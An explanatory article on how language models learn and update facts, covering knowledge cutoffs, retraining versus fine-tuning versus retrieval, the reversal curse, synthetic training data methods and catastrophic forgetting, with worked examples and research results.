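# Keeping a language model current: updating its weights, consulting an external knowledge base, and the problem of catastrophic forgetting

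## What a language model knows and where new facts can be put

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that prediction one word after another. Developers build the model by fitting it to an enormous collection of writing that ends on some date. If a company changes its chief executive a month after that date, the model doesn't change and will probably keep giving the old name. Developers can train the model further on newer text, or they can leave it alone and give it a document with the new name when someone asks. Both methods work to a degree but can go wrong.

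### How facts get into a model

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes its predictions from the tokens it has received and its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides training into three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment (also called preference training).

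Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the knowledge. The developer runs ordinary text through the model (books, websites, academic papers) and at every position compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, for a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the true token wₜ after the tokens before it. A token rated at 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token rated at 1% adds 4.6. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nobody types in facts. If thousands of pages give the same name for a company's chief executive, making that name probable lowers the loss, so the weights come to favour it. Researchers call what a model can answer this way, from its weights alone, its parametric knowledge.

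After pretraining, a model can only complete text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, which teaches the model to follow requests. In preference training, people compare answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely.

Text can also reach a model without training, through the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels. Text that a user or a piece of software places there can shape the answer, but it doesn't change the weights, and the next conversation starts without it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, over nine million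 times what fits in the window.

### Where the knowledge stops

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both Claude Fable 5.2 and the preceding version, Fable 5.1, so a higher version number does not guarantee newer knowledge.

A single cutoff date can't show both when a model's training data ends and how recent its reliable knowledge is. OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but according to its training summary, the web crawl ran until May and the latest data arrived on 6 August. Anthropic publishes two dates per model, one for the training data and one for "reliable knowledge". The two dates are the same on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page but differ for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of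 that model's training data, while the company's model table gives February 2025 as its knowledge cutoff. A user who relied on the later date would trust the model on five months of events that it covers thinly.

The gap can be far wider for a particular source. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a resource that a model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is calculated from the loss and is low when a model predicts a text well, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

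For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, the lowest point fell, as hoped, in March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's developers had included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the model matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training data. The first is that most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a new crawl picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The second is that the software developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed by a few edits or even by blank spaces. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The Pile did not have this problem because its makers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times and because it contained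 relatively little Common Crawl text. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. Including the new version of a document is therefore not enough if old versions outnumber it.

The two kinds of cutoff can differ by years. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the perplexity method to 13 open models and found that its dates missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ran to December 2023, the method gave May 2019. For their own probe, which uses verb tense, they prompted each model with "In 1960 there", "In 2020 there" and so on, and looked for the first year for which "is" or "will" was more probable than "was". That year differed from the true end of the data by 0.85 years on average.

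They treat the perplexity result as the poorer estimate, and it is poorer for finding out when the training data ended. But someone checking whether a model has the current version of a tax rule, or the current head of a company, needs to know which version dominates in the weights, and a correct verb tense is little evidence of that.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they have to measure cutoffs by asking the models questions. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and sorted them by the month in which the fact became public. Each model answers closed-book, meaning without documents. Li and colleagues fit a curve to its monthly accuracy, with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau, and record where the decline starts and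 ends. This allows for knowledge that declines gradually over several months. *HindsightBench* (2026), which also tests recall of dated outcomes, places the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 5 at October 2025, three months before the January 2026 cutoff that Anthropic states.

Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. The weights may therefore contain the name of a large bank's new head but not that of a small supplier's head appointed the same week.

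### What an ageing cutoff does to accuracy

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the effect with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from daily news. Each day, their software took six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR and had a language model write questions that the articles answered. A second pass scored the questions on seven criteria, including whether the answer was impossible to know before publication. They analysed 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. One question was which player would go on the injured list before a given baseball game.

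The phrasing makes every question a forecast, but a model can answer from memory if the event took place before its cutoff. For later events it has to predict. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end on true/false questions, where guessing yields 50%. On multiple choice, where guessing yields 25%, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%. Yearly averages for five of the eight models:

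| Model | Stated cutoff | True/false, 2020 | True/false, 2024 | Multiple choice, 2020 | Multiple choice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 56.9% | 70.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9% | 56.1% | 50.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 65.1% | 57.0% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 58.7% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 43.3% |

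Accuracy often falls faster after a model's stated cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after it. On true/false questions, however, the same model declined more slowly after the cutoff than before. Part of the drop in some models comes from refusals, because Dai and colleagues counted answers such as "I cannot predict the future" as wrong. This pushed two Mistral models below the 50% expected from guessing.

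In one test, a search program gave the model the five most relevant news articles from an archive that ended at least a day before the event. Accuracy was higher when the archive ended closer to the event, but it still fell over the years. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with no articles. None of the articles in the test could contain the answer, so the result is more about prediction than about looking up a known fact.

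In the more surprising test, Dai and colleagues gave the models the article each question came from. Accuracy then approached 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on newer articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had become outdated, and that retrieval does not remove the need for further training. That may be right, but there is room for doubt because all the models began to decline faster around September 2021, whatever their own cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections hold more text from before that date, but questions that gradually became harder would produce the same pattern. The percentages come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they should not be read as the error rates of current ones.

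### Three places for a new fact

Suppose in October 2026 a manufacturer replaces its chief executive, Anna Berg, with David Osei. A model with a June 2026 training cutoff still names Berg as chief executive. The correction can go into a new model, into the weights of the existing one, or into a document supplied with the question.

Full retraining means collecting new text that includes the announcement and pretraining a new model on it. This may still fail for the same reason as in the RedPajama case, because the collection would contain only a few weeks of news about Osei but years of pages about Berg.

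The bigger obstacle is money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5. That was about a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development, most of which went on experiments and other preparatory work. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. At $200 million a run, a developer that retrained every month would spend $2.4 billion a year, and Osei's name could still reach the model up to a month late.

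In practice it would be later than that. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. It put the model on the European market on 3 September 2026, four months after the stated cutoff, so the model could have lacked the name of a chief executive appointed in May on the day it was released. Developers do retrain, because new models are also better, but a company that needs the right name this week cannot wait for the next one.

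A developer can update the existing weights by training the finished model a little more. The training data can be raw news text (continued pretraining) or chosen examples (fine-tuning), such as "Who runs the company?" with the answer "David Osei". If the update works, the model gives the new name closed-book. This takes a small fraction of the computation of a full training run. But the new training can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier knowledge or ability. *LLMLagBench* (2025) cites this risk and the impracticality of adapting large models as reasons why major updates to released models are rare. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can absorb post-cutoff web text and daily news without that loss.

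The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and put the manufacturer's press release in an external knowledge base, a searchable collection of documents kept outside the model. When someone asks who runs the company, software finds the release and places it in the context window ahead of the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The change takes effect as soon as the document is in the collection, and deleting the document undoes it. Because the weights still favour Berg, the answer is correct only if the search finds the release and the model follows it.

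### Adding, replacing and retaining

Keeping a model current means adding new knowledge, updating outdated knowledge and retaining time-invariant knowledge, and a method can succeed at one of these while failing at another. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) defines these three kinds of knowledge by comparing the original training text with the newer text. New knowledge appears only in the newer text. Knowledge is outdated where the two texts contradict each other. Time-invariant knowledge comes from the original text and cannot conflict with the newer one, so an update should leave it unchanged.

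The change of chief executive involves all three. Osei's plan for a new factory is an addition, since the model has no earlier answer to replace. The name of the current chief executive has to be replaced. The founder's name has to stay the same, and so does the fact that Berg was in charge in 2025. The paper's example of this last kind of fact is the team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010, which no later transfer can alter. An update that replaced Berg's name with Osei's everywhere would give the right answer for today but the wrong one for 2025.

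*Carpe Diem* (2023) tested continued pretraining on all three and found problems with each. The models lost old knowledge, kept outdated facts and failed to learn the updated ones. Numbers and dates were especially hard to change. Earlier evaluations had concentrated on new and updated facts, so they could not detect the loss of old knowledge.

Supplying a fact in a retrieved document leaves the weights unchanged, so the model retains what it already knew. Adding a new fact creates no conflict, because the weights hold no competing answer. Replacing a fact is harder, because the press release names Osei but the answer stored in the weights is still Berg.

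## How training on text teaches a model new facts

The manufacturer in the earlier example, here called Halden Pumps, has replaced Anna Berg with David Osei. Training a model on this news makes Osei's name more probable after the wording used in the news. Users will word their questions differently, so whether they get Osei's name depends on how far the change carries over to other wordings.

### What one training step changes

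Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The chief executive of Halden Pumps is David Osei." By the time the model reaches "is", it has turned the company's name and its context into a long list of numbers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, call this list the key, k. They describe what happens next with a simplified model in which one table of weights, W, holds all the facts. Every possible answer y has its own list of numbers, u_y, and its score is

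s_y = u_yᵀ W k

A higher score means a higher probability. Training lowers the loss, here −log P(Osei), by moving each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. In the simplified model the whole change comes to

ΔW = η (u_Osei − ū) kᵀ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of all the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model gave each answer. The step raises Osei's score for this key and lowers every other answer's score roughly in proportion to that answer's probability, so Berg's score falls most.

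A single reading changes the model's probabilities only slightly. Suppose the model starts at 90% for Berg and 1% for Osei, with the rest spread thinly over other names, and η is 0.1. If all the lists have length one and the answers' lists don't overlap, one step raises Osei to about 1.2% and lowers Berg to about 89%. Osei overtakes Berg only after about 30 such steps.

Repetition alone may still not be enough, because the step is tied to a particular key. For an input with a different key, k′, the formula multiplies the effect by the overlap k·k′, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones. Training therefore makes Osei's name more probable after "Who runs Halden Pumps?" only to the extent that the question produces a key like the one in the training sentence. The overlap also does harm, because if another company has a similar key, Osei's name becomes more probable there too.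 Kaplan and colleagues developed the formula to explain this harm, and they use it to predict which facts are harmed more, but not by how much.

### Many wordings of the same fact

The best-known evidence on wording comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and then tested them on questions about the other half.

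The models had memorised the biographies. They predicted the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time, yet they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model and 1,350 passes over the text didn't solve the problem. Varying the text did:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
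|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could almost never predict the employer before reaching the word just ahead of it. The model had learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that gives only the name leaves out the earlier details the model needs to recall the employer. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could predict nearly every detail right after the name.

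Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing questions about half the people into the original training. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. They found that rewording some people's biographies improved answers about others.

These models had at most 682 million weights and were trained only on invented biographies. Later tests on ordinary pretrained models with 8 billion weights suggest the same, but the gain from rewording alone is much smaller.

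### Why "A is B" may not teach "B is A"

Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences, but the name always came before the details. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed how much that order matters in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. For facts that put the description first, as this one does, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, it produced the right description 50% of the time when given the name, but never the right name when given the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

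They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified the parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in their context window.

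The failure comes from the gradient, because a training step on "A is B" improves the prediction of B from A, and nothing in the loss rewards predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only on the forward statements, the weights needed to store the reverse association are exactly zero.

Later work suggests that the curse reflects a gap in the training text more than a fixed limit. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the Berglund experiment on Google's Gemini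 1.5 Flash and again found accuracy near zero. When they had a model reword and reverse each training sentence and added the results to the training data, accuracy came close to perfect. They also found some reversal without these additions when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts. A model that learns both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can use the second fact as further evidence that eagles are a type of bird.

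For the September 2026 benchmark *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues updated five models of 4 and 8 billion weights with recent cancer-trial results, such as one drug combination proving inferior to another. Continued training raised accuracy by 49 percentage points on questions worded as in training, 36 on rewordings and 19 when the question named the two treatments in the opposite order. It barely improved accuracy on open-ended comparisons and treatment recommendations. These tasks were not too hard for the models, which improved by 20 to 50 points when they were given the correct evidence. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on a specialist field. Accuracy reached 80% on questions like those in the training data, but was 0% both for new entities with uncommon names and on advanced reasoning.

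### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Because users ask questions, a developer may want to skip the documents and fine-tune directly on questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects the rest of a model's knowledge.

The researchers first tested which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already give correctly. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact Unknown. They labelled the other facts Known and sorted them into three grades by how reliably the model produced them. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on separate questions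 that could be answered only from what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked when it had fitted most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. As it went on to learn the rest, it gave more false answers to questions it had previously got right. With a half-and-half training set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only Unknown facts it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on the facts the model had known best it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs in a linear formula:

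accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

Each Unknown fact the model learned therefore hurt performance about as much as each Known fact helped it. Performance also fell somewhat on kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

They tried three remedies. Stopping at the peak and removing the Unknown facts both avoided the damage. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" kept accuracy at 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, which were fewer than 60% of the total. All three are sensible ways to teach a model a style of answering, but they work by leaving most of the new facts untaught, so they don't help someone who wants the model to learn Osei's name.

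Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same effect in 2026 with the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. It didn't fall when they trained the model only on known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage differently from Gekhman and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that a model which learns to give answers it has no basis for picks up a habit of doing so. If that were right, any new fact should do harm. Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places, some with names spliced from real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena) and some with random codes for names. The models learned both kinds completely, but ten thousand spliced names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while ten thousand codes lowered it by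 2.1. At a million facts, the losses were 39 points for the spliced names and at most 4 for the codes. The damage depends on the overlap between keys, as the formula above predicts, and real people and companies have names that resemble other names.

The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model from just before it was trained on the new facts, and added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's predictions drifted from the copy's. Forgetting of old facts fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones. The 2024 warning therefore still applies to plain fine-tuning, but not to fine-tuning in general. Both teams measured how well the model learned new facts using the same questions they had trained it on, so their results don't show that the model can use those facts.

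### Active Reading: many texts from one document

If a fact needs many wordings and both directions, and the world has published only one press release, the developer can have a language model write the other versions. Text of this kind goes by the name of synthetic data. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model decide what to write:

1. Give the model a document and ask for study strategies suited to it. One version of the prompt asks for ways to learn everything in the document. The other asks the model to imagine preparing for a particular test, such as a trivia contest, write the likely questions, and devise a strategy for each.
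2. Apply each strategy to the document separately. A history article might become a timeline, and a biography might become a quiz, a set of analogies or a text that connects the person to related people.
3. Repeat until there is enough text, then train on it. Lin and colleagues mixed in 10% ordinary pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 4 billion generated words per method and tested closed-book. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 deliberately obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench contains questions about company filings.

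| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, look-up questions | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test-specific prompt | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
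| None, but with the right document supplied | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well as the untrained model did when given the document. This is a weak baseline, because the untrained 8B model uses documents poorly, while a 70B model given the same documents scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, the trained model still scored about 18 points below even this weak baseline, both on look-up questions and overall.

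Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to restate a document. Generated questions levelled off later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Active Reading's texts were more varied, and Lin and colleagues think this is why it did better. Coverage does not explain the difference, because the generated questions contained slightly more of the test answers. Lin and colleagues did not test EntiGraph, another method of generating training text, because it had earlier done worse than generated questions. The 8B model learned more from texts it wrote itself than from texts written by the larger 70B model.

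The method needs a lot of text. The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, so 4 billion words is well over half a million words per article. Accuracy also fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, which they countered by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more pretraining text. When they applied the method to all of Wikipedia, with a trillion generated tokens, the 8B model's score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama's 405B model scored 17.1%, but the 8B model still got more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

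### PASTA: facts from after the cutoff

Llama had almost certainly seen those Wikipedia articles in pretraining, so the SimpleWikiQA result mostly shows that training can strengthen knowledge the model already held weakly. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, tested news that their model could not have read. They took 128 Japanese culture and entertainment articles from May to July 2024, shortened the long ones to about 500 characters, and taught them to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose cutoff is December 2023.

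Each round has three stages. The model first trains on 200 rewordings of every article, then on 50 questions and answers per article. In the third stage, it answers the training questions itself, and preference training pushes it towards the reference answers and away from its own. In one example, a singer's songs held the top three places in Thailand's chart. After the first stage, the model credited the singer with chart positions in the wrong countries. After the second, it named the right songs but added an invented six-week run at number one. After the third, it named only the three songs.

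On newly generated questions, accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.54 after one round and to 0.68 at best. Training on questions and answers alone reached at most 0.26 in seven rounds. The best accuracy fell to 0.32 without the rewordings, 0.30 without the question training and 0.46 without the preference training. The number of questions mattered most. With 500 per article instead of 50, accuracy reached 0.82 after two rounds.

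That figure comes from one model and one type of news, and with a sample of 100 questions its margin of error is about 0.08 either way. The test questions were new, but they came from the same procedure and the same short articles as the training questions. With 500 training questions on 500 characters of text, many test questions must have been close to ones the model had practised. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test reversed questions separately, or questions that combine a new fact with an old one. The result does show that an 8B model can learn the details of fresh news well enough to answer direct questions about it.

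### A worked example

Halden Pumps publishes this announcement: "Halden Pumps has appointed David Osei as chief executive from 12 October 2026. He succeeds Anna Berg, who had led the company since 2017." A developer could turn it into texts like these:

| Type of text | Example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Halden Pumps is now under the leadership of David Osei, who took over on 12 October 2026. | The model recalls the fact only after the original words. |
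| New sentence order, full names | Anna Berg led Halden Pumps from 2017. David Osei became chief executive of Halden Pumps on 12 October 2026. | The model needs the earlier details before it can produce the later ones. |
| Reversed statement | David Osei is the chief executive of Halden Pumps. | The model can go from the company to Osei but not from Osei to the company. |
| Question with explained answer | Who runs Halden Pumps? David Osei, because he succeeded Anna Berg on 12 October 2026. | The model has memorised the text but can't use it to answer, or still answers Berg. |
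| Question about the past | Who ran Halden Pumps in March 2026? Anna Berg, because Osei did not take over until October. | The model replaces Berg with Osei at every date. |
| Question that needs an inference | A supplier is writing to the head of Halden Pumps in November 2026. Whom should it address? David Osei, because he has held the post since October. | The model can state the fact but doesn't apply it. |

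The reversals need checking. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names does not always give a true statement. The correct reversal of "Osei succeeded Berg" is "Berg was Osei's predecessor". A generator that wrote "Berg succeeded Osei" instead would teach the model a falsehood in as many wordings as the truth.

The evidence is weakest for the inference questions. Lampinen and colleagues improved performance on simple deductions by adding model-written inferences to the training data, but had little success where the training text contained only one fact about a subject. The model has other knowledge about a large manufacturer to connect with the appointment, but if a start-up appears in the training data only through its press release, the developer would have to write out the inferences that matter.

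Six texts would be too few in any case, since PASTA used 200 rewordings and at least 50 questions for each short article. The developer should also hold out some questions of every type for testing. In MedKIT, the 49-point gain on the trained question would have looked like success to anyone who had not also tested the reversed question.

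## Why new training erases old knowledge and how to measure the loss

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small neural network the sums that contain a one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them correctly, then taught it the sums that contain a two. It soon could no longer answer the first set correctly. Language models can fail the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with 2 million weights, first to add, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add and keep only the last three digits. Each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

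### How learning one fact damages another

A training step on new data follows the gradient of the new loss, g_new. The loss on old data has its own gradient, g_old. To a first approximation, a step of size η on the new data changes the old loss by

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

A training step on new data also lowers the loss on the old data if the gradients for the two point in broadly the same direction, giving a positive dot product, and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions, giving a negative one.

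Two facts and two weights are enough to see this happen. Let the model's answer be the dot product of its weights with the question's key. The weights (1, 0) store an old fact with key (1, 0) and value 1. A new fact has key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1. For the new key the model answers 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the key, or (0.96, 1.28), and one full step with η = 1 gives

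(1, 0) − (0.96, 1.28) = (0.04, −1.28)

The answer for the new key is now 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.8 × 1.28 = −1, the correct value. But the answer for the old key has fallen from 1 to 0.04. This fall of 0.96 equals the error on the new fact (1.6) times the overlap between the two keys (0.6). The same kind of overlap made similar names harmful in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

Smaller steps end at the same weights. With η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.904, −0.128). The model fitted the old fact perfectly before that step, so the old gradient was zero and the formula predicts no harm. At the new weights, the old gradient is (−0.096, 0) and the new one is (0.864, 1.152). Their dot product is −0.083, so they conflict, and the next step raises the old loss from 0.005 to 0.017.

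The model could have kept both facts, since the weights (1, −2) give 1 for the old key and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for the new one. It lost the old fact because it was trained on one fact after the other. Alternating between the two would have avoided this. If each correction of the new fact is followed by a step on the old one, the old answer straight after each correction is 0.04, then 0.65, 0.88 and 0.96, and the weights approach (1, −2). Mixing old material into the new in this way is called replay.

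A model can also have too few weights to fit a new fact along with all the old ones. Suppose the weights (1, 0) also fit a second old fact, with key (0, 1) and value 0. No other pair of weights fits both old facts, and this pair gives the wrong answer for the new key. Learning the new fact therefore makes the model wrong on at least one old fact, whatever the order of training.

### Does the model run out of room?

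Large models could be forgetting for either reason. Marek and colleagues estimate that current language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. Training the best model for a given budget takes about 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight, but developers train some small models, which are cheap to run, on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

Researchers trained a model with 6 million weights on a mixture of English and Spanish, using either 20 or 17,000 tokens per weight. They then trained it further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing its predictions on text like the original mixture. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. In a related test, strong penalties stopped small or heavily trained models from reaching the target in Spanish, while weak penalties let them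 reach it but with severe forgetting.

When a model had room for new knowledge, forgetting depended mostly on the training method. Replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing the model's size did, and it didn't require the original training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before the new training and used it to generate the replay text. This eliminated forgetting in the four-task experiment. In a 205-million-weight model trained first on general web text and then on mathematics, generated text preserved old knowledge as effectively as real training text.

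The largest model tested was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Given only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages that resembled its training data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Plain fine-tuning on Verilog, a language for designing chips, lowered its scores on general knowledge and science. Penalising changes to its predictions on replay text prevented nearly all of this loss, whether the text came from the model itself or from another developer's training collection. But training the model to predict the other developer's text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because that text was also new material to learn.

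A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and halving the rate doubles the number of steps. Replay allowed fast training at a high rate without much forgetting.

Apart from the Llama test, most of these experiments used very small models, with no more than 46 million weights. For factual updates, though, the results of Kaplan and colleagues support the same conclusion. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits. The 8,000 new facts that harmed old ones in their models would fill one part in 20,000 of that space, assuming a generous 100 bits each, so even a full model would have to give up very little to store them. Capacity also cannot explain why random codes did less damage than realistic names, since a code takes at least as much room to store. If a large model forgets old facts after training on a month of company news,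 its developer should therefore suspect the training method first. Capacity is a more serious concern for small, heavily trained models and for very large updates.

### What predicts how much a model forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They compared fine-tuning on fixed answers with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with RL improved on the new task, and their benchmark scores barely changed. The models trained on fixed answers reached similar scores on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

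The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ P_old(y) log (P_old(y) / P_new(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model assigns less probability to answers that were likely under the old one. A developer can calculate it without any data from the old tasks.

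RL takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times on a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues did their closest tests on a small image network. It first learned to classify clothes and handwritten digits, then trained on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

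They then worked out which correct labels would keep the image network closest to its starting point and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than it had with RL. Fine-tuning on answers written by an RL-trained model also did as well as RL. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from the answers used in training, and a developer can get it without running RL.

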